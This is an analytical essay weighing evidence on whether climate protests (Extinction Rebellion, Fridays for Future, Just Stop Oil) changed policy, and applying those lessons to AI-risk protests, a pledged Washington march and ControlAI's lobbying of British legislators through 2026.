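Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and bridges in central London for eleven days in April 2019. It wanted the government to declare a climate emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and set up a citizens' assembly. On 1 May the House of Commons passed a motion from Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, declaring an emergency. Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail* (2019) credits the group with winning one of its three demands. Corbyn cited an "unprecedented upsurge of climate activism", so protest very probably influenced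 the motion. But the motion, like the nuclear freeze resolution of 1983, was not binding.

The net-zero law of June 2019 was a much bigger change. It committed Britain to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 to no more than it removes from the air. Ministers had asked their official advisers for advice on such a target in October 2018, about two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The advisers recommended 2050 on 2 May, the day after the emergency motion. The protests may have helped the government accept this advice within six weeks, but Theresa May had also announced her resignation by then and had little time left to secure a legacy. The protesters had wanted net zero by 2025.

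The share of Britons who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17 percent before the blockades to 29 percent afterwards, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Greta Thunberg also visited Parliament that month, and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change, so the rise can't be attributed to the blockades alone.

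### The school strikes and Germany's climate package

Thunberg's school strike grew into Fridays for Future, a movement of pupils who missed lessons to protest. In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (2024), Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues count 3,906 climate protests in Germany in 2019, spread over 186 days. About 300,000 people in Germany joined the first global strike on 15 March. The movement peaked that September, when organisers claimed about 4 million participants worldwide in a single day.

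The German government announced its climate package on the day of the September strike. The coalition parties had finished negotiating that morning, so the day's turnout can't have affected the terms, though they knew that a large strike was coming. The package put a price on carbon from heating and transport fuels, starting at €10 a tonne. In December the government raised this to €25 to get the package through the upper house, where the Greens had influence because they shared power in many states. A new law also set yearly emissions limits for each sector of the economy. The law's target of cutting emissions by 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030 dated from 2010.

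The strikes probably increased the pressure to act. Fabel and colleagues report that the share of Germans who named the environment as one of the most pressing issues rose from about 10 percent to almost 60 percent during 2019, after staying near 4 percent from 2000 to 2018. General concern about the climate had been growing since 2013, according to Holz, an energy economist, so what changed suddenly was how urgent people thought the problem was. *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020) notes that the Greens had drawn level with the conservatives in German polls by the second half of 2019. The governing parties could see that they were losing voters over the issue.

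In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled the country's climate law inadequate, and the government then raised its 2030 emissions reduction target to 65 percent. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* lists the ruling among the developments that followed the protests. Young activists were among those who brought the case, but the judges based their ruling on the constitution.

The strikes did less for international agreement. Three months after the September peak, governments met in Madrid for the annual UN climate talks, and organisers said hundreds of thousands of people marched there. The delegates failed to agree on rules for trading carbon credits and postponed the decision for a year.

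### Repeated protests and the Green vote

Repeated strikes in a German town probably won the Greens more votes than a single strike would have, but how much a fifth or tenth strike added is uncertain. The main evidence is Valentim's working paper *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, which uses difference-in-differences to compare changes in the Green vote between towns with and without strikes. For example, if the Green vote rose by 6 points in towns with strikes and by 4 points in towns without them, the strikes added 2 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

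Valentim found that exposure to the strikes raised the Green vote and that repeated exposure raised it further. *The Impact of Climate-Based Natural Disasters* (Laffan, Mallock and colleagues, 2025), a research summary that Valentim co-wrote, puts the overall gain at 2 to 2.5 percentage points and reports that it grew with repeated exposure, up to 15 times. Climate Emergency Fund puts the gain at 2.16 points, with about half a point for each additional protest.

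The half-point figure is an average, so it can't show whether a tenth protest added as much as a second. If every protest added half a point, 15 protests in a town would have added 7.5 points to the Greens' vote there, more than the party's national gain of about 6 points between the 2017 and 2021 federal elections. Either the effect shrank after the first few protests, or the towns with the most protests were already moving towards the Greens. The second is a serious possibility because activists tend to organise most often where they have the most support.

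Fabel and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by combining protest records with mobile phone data on how many people travelled to protests from each county. The Green vote rose by 0.76 points more in counties where total participation was one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how much counties typically differed.) They then used rain on 15 March 2019 as a natural experiment and got a smaller estimate of 0.43 points, with an interval from just above zero to 0.85. A more conventional version of the calculation gave 2.3 points but was too imprecise to rule out zero. The evidence that the strikes caused the gain is therefore fairly weak.

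Rain on the day of the first global strike reduced participation in later strikes as well, much as rain on the Tea Party's first rallies reduced attendance a year later. A successful first day therefore seems to have helped the movement grow. Böken (2023) found that strikes in Europe also prompted strikes elsewhere through social media. On average, a week of protests in one place set off protests in 0.28 other places the following week, which is too few for a movement to keep growing in this way alone, so organisers still had to recruit.

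Fabel and colleagues estimate that the protests account for about 7 percent of the Greens' gains from 2019 to 2021, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*. Much of the effect on votes may have come through families. In survey data, the team found that people living with children under 18 became more likely to switch to the Greens as local protest increased, while other people did not. Few AI protesters can count on this kind of influence, because most are not the children of the voters they need to persuade.

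The effect may have come quickly. Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024) found that the strikes increased Green support in the European elections of May 2019, about ten weeks after the first global strike. In either case, the Greens needed proportional representation to turn a few more percentage points of the vote into seats, and neither Britain nor the United States uses it for its national legislature.

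### Politicians' speech and public concern

In *Does Protest Influence Political Speech?* (2023), Barrie, Fleming and Rowan examined whether school strikes affected what British politicians said. They matched strikes in each constituency with 2.4 million tweets and about 150,000 parliamentary speeches by 553 members of Parliament (MPs) between June 2017 and December 2019. They compared each MP's tweets and speeches around the time of a local strike with that MP's usual ones, and adjusted for changes over time that affected all MPs.

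A local protest was associated with 0.109 more climate tweets per day over that day and the next, with an interval of 0.066 to 0.152. On the day itself the estimate was 0.211, or about one more tweet for every five protests. The increase is large relative to the 2019 average of about one climate tweet per MP every 16 days, but very small as a political result. Barrie and colleagues found no effect on speeches in Parliament, even when they looked at the whole following week or the next day the Commons sat.

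The first protest in a constituency prompted its MP to tweet more, and MPs who had already seen several protests did not respond significantly more or less to the next one. The response faded within days each time.

Like the rainfall studies, this study can't detect an effect that reached everyone at once. The MPs together sent about 6 climate tweets a day in 2017 and 2018 and 34 a day in 2019, and the number of climate speeches more than tripled. The protests as a whole may have caused part of that rise, even if it made little difference which constituency they took place in.

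Repeated protests seem to have mattered more in Germany. Climate Emergency Fund summarises Schürmann's *The impact of local protests on political elite communication* (2023) as finding that legislators with more strikes in their districts posted more about the climate and engaged more with climate policy in parliamentary debates. Repetition increased both effects. British party leaders and timetables leave ordinary MPs little room to raise a subject in the Commons, which might explain some of the difference.

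Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, used a German survey that interviews people throughout the year. They compared people who happened to answer in the two weeks before one of 17 prominent protests with people who answered in the two weeks after, 24,535 responses in all. The share concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after the protests, with an interval of about 0.3 to 2.1. The estimate was 1.0 points for school strikes and 1.6 for civil disobedience, such as blocking coal mines, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

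The gains were smaller when more people were already concerned, shrinking by about 1.4 points for every 10 points of existing concern. Brehm and Gruhl did not test whether a fifth protest worked less well than a first, but the pattern suggests that a campaign gains less from raising awareness as more people become concerned. It would then need to turn that concern into votes or pressure.

Streyczek (2025), using similar comparisons, found no significant effect on support for the Greens or on worry about the environment, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an increase of about a point. Streyczek also found that environmental attitudes began shifting a day or two before the protests and fell back within three days, which would make simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. Brehm and Gruhl's result held when they excluded the week before each protest, so this problem probably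 doesn't explain it.

*The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders* (Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that separated the effect of turnout from that of the protest itself. Higher turnout made people think the movement was more capable of achieving something, but it did not change their views on the environment or how they intended to vote. This is useful to organisers who want to recruit, but it gives little support to the idea that a very large crowd persuades onlookers of its cause.

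### Just Stop Oil and the radical flank effect

*Seeking attention, provoking reactance* (Bitschnau, 2024) describes how, after the pandemic, more radical groups took over from the school strikers and preferred civil disobedience to mass rallies. The best known in Britain was Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022 and demanded an end to new oil, gas and coal projects. It first blockaded oil depots, according to Waging Nonviolence (2023), and later disrupted roads, museums and sporting events.

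These small actions attracted far more press coverage than much larger peaceful protests. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) compares them with "the Big One", a legal gathering that Extinction Rebellion held in London in April 2023 after turning away from disruption. The Big One drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil more often that month. The government ignored Extinction Rebellion's deadline for opening talks. The planners of the Washington march should expect even a very large crowd to compete for attention with a few people who do something outrageous.

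Most of the coverage was about the disruption. The most common subject categories for articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil were civil unrest and crime. Nearly a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles mentioning the group used the term "eco-zealots", and the *Mail* is Britain's best-selling paid newspaper. But the protests also brought climate change to readers of sports news. In July 2023, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with an average of 157.

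Supporters of such tactics often defend them by citing the radical flank effect, the effect of a more extreme group on support for moderate groups in the same movement. It can be positive, if the moderates look more reasonable by comparison, or negative, if people start to dislike the whole movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found a positive effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, on the animal rights and climate movements.

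In a study by Social Change Lab, Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which suggests a link between the two.

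However, the annual UN climate talks opened the same week and could by themselves have increased support for environmental groups. People who followed news of the talks may also have heard more about Just Stop Oil.

Evidence from Germany suggests that the radical flank effect is brief and depends on the audience. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They looked at how coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles and comments in left-leaning outlets were more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of the movement alone would predict. Comments in right-leaning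 outlets were less favourable. Over longer periods the positive effects disappeared.

Fridays for Future and the Greens criticised Last Generation's blockades, and a leading Green politician said they alienated people, Clean Energy Wire reported. Last Generation still won some concessions through disruption. It offered to stop blocking roads in cities that promised faster emissions cuts and citizens' councils, and several cities considered or negotiated such deals, according to Clean Energy Wire. Those cities could end the blockades by making promises within their own powers.

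### Just Stop Oil's claim of victory

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests because it had won. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised not to issue new North Sea oil and gas licences, and Just Stop Oil says its demand is now government policy. The policy closely matches the group's central demand and came within about three years.

Critics, including leading politicians, had said throughout that the protests were counterproductive. Berglund and colleagues assessed this charge by asking whether the group had turned the public against climate policy, turned the public against climate activists, damaged the policy itself, or led to tougher treatment of protesters. They found that it had not turned the public or policymakers against the net-zero target. Its effects on support for activists and on repression were less clear.

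They also credit Just Stop Oil with making new licences a prominent issue that politicians had to address. This does not show that the group caused Labour's decision. Labour already had ambitious plans for clean energy and might have adopted the policy anyway. Its leaders condemned the protests, while the Conservatives tried to associate the party with them. Labour also had to win an election before it could carry out the policy.

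### Tougher laws and weaker climate policy

By the time Just Stop Oil stopped, its members faced much harsher penalties for their tactics. A 2022 law set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance, and a 2023 law created new offences, such as attaching oneself to objects or other people. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison for planning the M25 protests. The Court of Appeal shortened their sentences in March 2025, the month the group announced its end. Given the harsher penalties, success may not have been the group's only reason for stopping.

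Just Stop Oil can't have prompted the 2022 law by itself, because the government introduced the bill a year before the group began its protests. Extinction Rebellion's blockades are a more likely influence. Such measures make some activists more determined. Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, surveyed people on Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list and found that repression mostly strengthened committed activists' intentions to take disruptive action. The survey can't show how many less committed people stayed at home, and a movement that wants a very large march needs those people most.

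Researchers disagree about how often disruptive protest reduces public support. Environmental Health News' *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* reports that a review of 50 studies found shifts in opinion and news coverage without a backlash. Mayrhofer and colleagues write that experiments with invented groups often find that disruption reduces support, while studies of real groups tend to find no harm or some benefit. The experiments better isolate the effect of disruption, but they mostly measure first reactions to an unfamiliar group.

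Governments have also weakened some of the policies that followed the 2019 protests. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government delayed a ban on new petrol cars by five years. In October 2025 the party, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the law that contains the net-zero target. Germany dropped the binding limits for individual sectors from its climate law in 2024. Energy prices and the cost of new heating systems probably contributed more to these reversals than road blockades did. Berglund and colleagues note that opponents have used the net-zero target to mobilise people against climate policy.

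Six years of school strikes had not kept a large crowd ready to defend climate policy when it came under attack. A Fridays for Future strike in Berlin before the German election of February 2025 drew 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*. This matters for AI because a treaty would need defenders for as long as governments might want to leave it.

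## Demonstrations about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Protests about AI risk are still tiny compared with the climate marches. The largest in any one place, in London on 21 November 2026, drew about 1,000 people by the higher estimates, a hundredth of the crowd the Washington march's planners want. Protests this small are unlikely to have changed a law by themselves, but they offer some evidence on whether early crowds lead to bigger ones.

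### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, now the group's director, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only people there. PauseAI planned protests in seven places in six countries for 21 October that year, including San Francisco, London, The Hague and Melbourne. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, argued that money could not replace people who turned up in person. PauseAI planned another protest for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where Britain was about to host an international summit on AI safety, according to the advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety (2023).

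This table lists the main events, with dashes where there is no figure.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Main demand | Organisers' figure | Reporters' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | A pause in AI development | 2 | – |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven places in six countries | PauseAI and others | A pause in AI development | – | – |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Company heads should publicly back a pause | 300 to 500 | About 300 at the peak |
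| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Stop the AI Race | Each company should agree to pause if all the others do | – | "Dozens" to nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race | The same | – | Hundreds |
| 15 or 16 September 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | No next generation of AI | – | – |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, outside a technology conference | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | – | About two dozen |
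| 20 October 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | A freeze on AI development | – | About two dozen outside OpenAI |
| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK | A treaty to pause the most advanced AI | – | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | – | Hundreds |

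Estimates for the same crowd can differ widely. For the London march in February, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives about 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, put the opening rally at 100. These figures could all be right, because people may have come and gone. But a volunteer in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) claimed to have marched with "thousands", which can't be right.

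*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports "dozens" of protesters at the San Francisco march in March, while *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reports nearly 200. For the London march in November, *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS, a Caracas newspaper) and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both report about 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (Anadolu Agency, Turkey) reports "hundreds". In crowds this small, an error of a few hundred determines whether attendance in London more than tripled between February and November or only doubled.

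### A pause, a treaty or regulation

Stop the AI Race had the most precise demand. It asked the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing the development of more advanced models if every other major company credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because of this demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). A company can agree without falling behind its rivals, since it doesn't have to stop until they do. But the same condition allows a chief executive who doubts that Chinese companies would ever join to accept the demand and expect never to have to pause.

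Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Co-founder Frieda Lurken, who also helped found Extinction Rebellion, wants people who fear AI could cause human extinction to work with people who object to its present harms. Transformer's reporter found that many of the February marchers were worried about data centres and their water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they thought AI was copying their work. Several marchers had not followed that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the organisers had reached beyond people already involved in debates about AI.

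In Lohmann's model, politicians learn more from a varied crowd, but a minister watching the February march could not have told how many of the 300 wanted a pause and how many wanted better protection for artists. The October walkout had the same problem. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes signs outside OpenAI that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a college north of New York City, and those interviewed in News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) were worried about entry-level jobs and about classmates who could no longer write an essay.

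The designer of the Washington pledge page predicted that a long-running movement would fill up with general hostility to technology companies, and these events partly support that prediction. The December march in London did not ask for a pause or a treaty. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and calls for regulation. But the November march kept its focus on a global pause and still drew more people than the broad coalition had in February. This suggests that a narrow demand need not keep people away. It doesn't show that a narrow demand attracts more people, because some of the growth must be due to the publicity about extinction in September.

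### Whether one crowd leads to a larger one

Attendance in London rose from two people in 2023 to a few dozen in the summer of 2025, about 300 in February 2026 and perhaps 1,000 that November, which fits the view that crowds grow from earlier crowds. PauseAI UK says its turnout has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the February crowd would have grown to about 710 by the November march. A crowd of 1,000 would have beaten that trend, and one of "hundreds" may have matched it. But growth slowed from at least sixfold in the eight months before February to little more than threefold in the nine months after, even with the help of September's news. If attendance doubles every seven months from now on, it will reach 100,000 in the autumn of 2030.

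In San Francisco, the crowds shrank. Hunter (2026), who covered the July march in *Photos*, saw hundreds of people there. Two months later, when the dangers of AI were getting heavy news coverage, about two dozen people came to a rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI in October.

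The day of the week probably explains much of the difference in turnout. The marches that drew hundreds took place on Saturdays, while the September rally was on a Thursday morning and the October walkout on a Tuesday. The walkout was also spread across about 50 sites. If the average site drew between 25 and 50 people, the total was 1,250 to 2,500, more than at any of the London marches, but the crowd looked small on camera at each site.

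The Dreamforce protest, which drew two dozen people, is the best example so far of the danger that worries the Washington planners. Five days earlier, the head of Anthropic had called for slower progress. A politician who saw the local television report might have concluded that fear of AI was stronger inside the companies than among the public. But nobody has shown that the poor turnout did harm, and the next London march drew a bigger crowd.

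### The pledge to march on Washington

The Washington march relies on what economists call an assurance contract, in which people commit to something only if enough others do too. If 100,000 people pledge to attend, the organisers will set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. Otherwise, they will put their effort into something else. This means people don't have to stay at home for fear that hardly anyone else will come. One supporter was willing to fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000.

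Early in 2026, when the page's designer promoted the march pledge on LessWrong, an online forum, 711 people had signed. The designer hoped to pass 1,000, when visitors might start to think the march could happen and sign up in larger numbers. On 31 May, the page for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies showed 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the 100,000 target, and another 1,896 people had asked to be kept informed. At the pace of those months, the pledge would take most of a century to reach its target.

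That calculation may understate the march's prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not yet promoted the march heavily, and the May count came before public interest surged in September. PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups that month, according to Foot, so the number of pledges has probably risen substantially too. But even ten times the May figure would be about a tenth of the pledges the march needs.

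The number of pledges may also not match the number of marchers. One reader pointed out that even with 30 days' notice, they could attend on fewer than half of all possible dates. The designer suspected that most people who signed would not be making a firm promise. If half of 100,000 signers came, the crowd would be 50,000. But 100,000 pledges would itself be news, and the coverage might attract people who had never signed.

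Supporters disagree about how much marchers should have to believe. According to the page, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. One reader agreed with the general direction of the march but put the chance of this below 50 percent, and another pledged despite disagreeing with the claim. The designer accepts that a march of this size would need a broader message, and has considered "Build an Off Switch", a demand that governments prepare the means to stop AI development later. A broader message would bring in more people but might leave them less united. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment on Belgian politicians, numbers and unity had similar effects, so the loss of unity could offset much of the gain from higher turnout.

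The reply that crowds grow from earlier crowds led some readers to suggest a first march in San Francisco, New York or London, where more supporters already live. The designer doubts that more than a few thousand people in any one city would come, so organizers of a march of 100,000 would have to recruit most of the crowd from the wider public wherever they held it. The designer also sees little sense in asking 90,000 people to travel to San Francisco, because the demand for a treaty is aimed at Washington. This is a good argument for holding the final march in Washington, but a weaker one against starting small, because a local march can also be a way to recruit the wider public.

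The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly support either side. The London protest showed that a group can draw several hundred people or more without help from celebrities. But every AI protest so far has drawn far fewer than the 10,000 people one reader proposed as a first step, so they don't test whether drawing 10,000 would take nearly as much work as drawing 100,000, as the designer believes. By May, sign-ups to the pledge had not begun to accelerate.

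One reader proposed combining the two approaches, with a large pledge for Washington and smaller ones for individual cities. The pledge page already mentions that the organisers may hold smaller marches in other cities around the world. Local pledges would let supporters meet people from their own area, as the Tea Party's rallies did, and each city could reach its target years before the national march. Conditional pledges can also work within a company. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post written to recruit for the July march, advised employees of AI companies to agree with colleagues that they would go if the others went. If ten of them went, no single employee would be the focus of news coverage.

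### September 2026 in order

Most of the pre-mid-month dates in this table come from the sign-up page for Irreplaceable's walkout. That page quotes the insiders and politicians whose warnings suited its cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar present their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives |
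| 8 September | Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent |
| 9 September | Senator Chris Murphy urges people to read a warning about the race between AI companies |
| 10 September | Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, calls for a slowdown |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower progress in AI |
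| 14 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns that people could lose control of the future to AI |
| 15 or 16 September | PauseAI UK protests outside Downing Street |
| 17 September | About two dozen people protest outside Dreamforce |
| 19 September | A Pull the Plug activist interrupts an AI event in London |
| 26 September | The United States and China agree to open talks on superintelligence |

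The bill came before Coxon's resignation, so the resignation can't have prompted it. The September street protests came after the insiders' warnings, so the protests can't have caused the warnings. Two days before the Dreamforce rally, Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that Amodei had already endorsed a slowdown and that OpenAI was postponing its plan to sell shares to the public. The protests of February, March and July could have influenced the warnings, but the last of these was two months old by September.

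Miller credited Coxon with September's change, though he had every reason to credit the protests. He told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown steadily for three years, and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The activist who interrupted the London event took her most alarming claim from an Anthropic researcher. She shouted that people were frightened to hear of a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, according to Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

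The estimate changed slightly as it spread. Hubinger had spoken of the next decade, which runs to 2036, but Foot's article gives a 10 percent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", and Miller used the same deadline. Mistakes like this can weaken a campaign that relies on insiders' authority, because an opponent can point out that the insider never gave that date.

This sequence fits Lohmann's account of how leaders learn from protest. A researcher who quits a leading AI company to speak out gives up a lot and knows things that the public doesn't. Joining hundreds of people on a Saturday march through San Francisco takes far less sacrifice and no inside knowledge. Protests can combine large numbers with inside knowledge if insiders join, which is why *You should come to the AI protest* appealed to company employees in particular. It argued that nurses and artists can't say that they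 are building these systems and still want development to slow down. According to Dada, some former employees of AI companies joined the March protest.

### What the protests can take credit for

The protesters' best claim to have influenced a company leader concerns Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Stop The AI Race notes that he told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, the main demand of its protest against his company the previous September. At the same meeting, Amodei said that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved. The protest may have helped bring the question up for discussion. But Hassabis could have held this view for years, and his answer did not commit him to anything, because some rival was always likely to refuse. The San Francisco march in March asked three companies for a firm public commitment,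 and none of them responded publicly.

The British government's response is even harder to attribute to the protests. On Tuesday 15 September Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology and was ready to work with other countries. Foot dates the protest outside Downing Street to the same day, but IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the day after. Either way, Haigh was responding to the developers' warnings. The protesters may have helped keep the subject in the news, but in mid-October Britain still had no law specific to AI, according to a House of Commons Library report cited by CiudadCCS.

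PauseAI UK can take more credit for being ready when the public became alarmed. Its scenario for a march of a million people depends on volunteers being in place before a shock, and September was a mild test of that plan. The group held a protest within about a week of Coxon's resignation and its largest march ten weeks later. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 new sign-ups, the November crowd amounted to at most one in twenty of them, even if every marcher was new. Most people who sign up to a campaign online will not attend a march, and the same is probably true of people who have only asked for updates about the Washington march.

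Much of the public's support for limits on AI existed before the protests grew, so the protests probably did not create it. In October 2023, when AI protests were still tiny, a British poll by YouGov and Control AI, a campaign group, found that 60 percent of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The result should be read with some caution, because Campaign for AI Safety, which reported it, wanted such restrictions itself, and people often agree with proposals they have barely thought about. Even so, when a campaign starts with majority support, persuading the public matters less than convincing politicians that the public cares.

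Transformer also reports newer research by Social Change Lab, in which autonomous weapons did more than any other issue to make AI seem threatening. This might help organisers choose speakers, but neither that research nor the 2023 poll measured the effect of a protest. The methods researchers used for other movements would be hard to apply here. Rain might have kept people away from some of the October walkout's 50 sites, but a difference of a dozen protesters would be too small to show up in a city's votes. A survey that questioned the same people before and after the November march could have detected a change in opinion, if enough of them had heard about the march.

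## Sustained campaigns on AI: legislators, local permits and bills

Since 2024, campaigners have briefed legislators in person, residents have fought data centres near their homes, and members of Parliament and Congress have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Only the local campaigns have clearly won binding decisions, and those concern land use rather than AI. None of the national bills has become law.

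### Briefing politicians in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group with 9 to 15 full-time staff, meets politicians one at a time, explains why superintelligence might cause human extinction, and asks them to sign a public statement. About three of its staff do this work in Britain. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the aim as building common knowledge, so that politicians who worry about AI can see that others do too. The designer of the Washington march wants a crowd to give worried politicians the same political cover that ControlAI tries to provide with colleagues' signatures.

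According to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Both authors belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose. They say collecting the signatures took sixteen months, starting in December 2024, but ControlAI dates its first briefings to September 2024, so recruitment was somewhat slower than they suggest.

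ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed afterwards. At that rate, the meetings produced roughly 80 signatures, and the rest came by email or before a meeting began. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who decline, so ControlAI's success rate is likely to fall as it works through the rest of Parliament.

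lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison looks less impressive if it covers only MPs, whose votes matter most for passing a law. The monthly rates here are calculated from lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | Demand | MPs recruited | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
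| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two campaigns. If members of the Lords are included, it recruited faster than Zero Hour. Its task was harder, because most MPs already knew about climate change and the European Union, while few had heard of superintelligence. The Big Ask's figure counts signatures on a parliamentary motion, and signing one commits an MP to very little. ControlAI did well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but its record is less exceptional than lgonza suggests.

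### From signatures to British legislation

The statement the 125 politicians signed calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but does not mention a ban or a treaty. A smaller group of more than 70 MPs and peers went further in a letter dated 11 September 2026, asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

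The letter backed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel used a procedure that gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass, because Parliament has little time for them unless the government helps. The Commons scheduled the bill's next stage, its second reading, for 13 November.

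On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were open to narrower measures on national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

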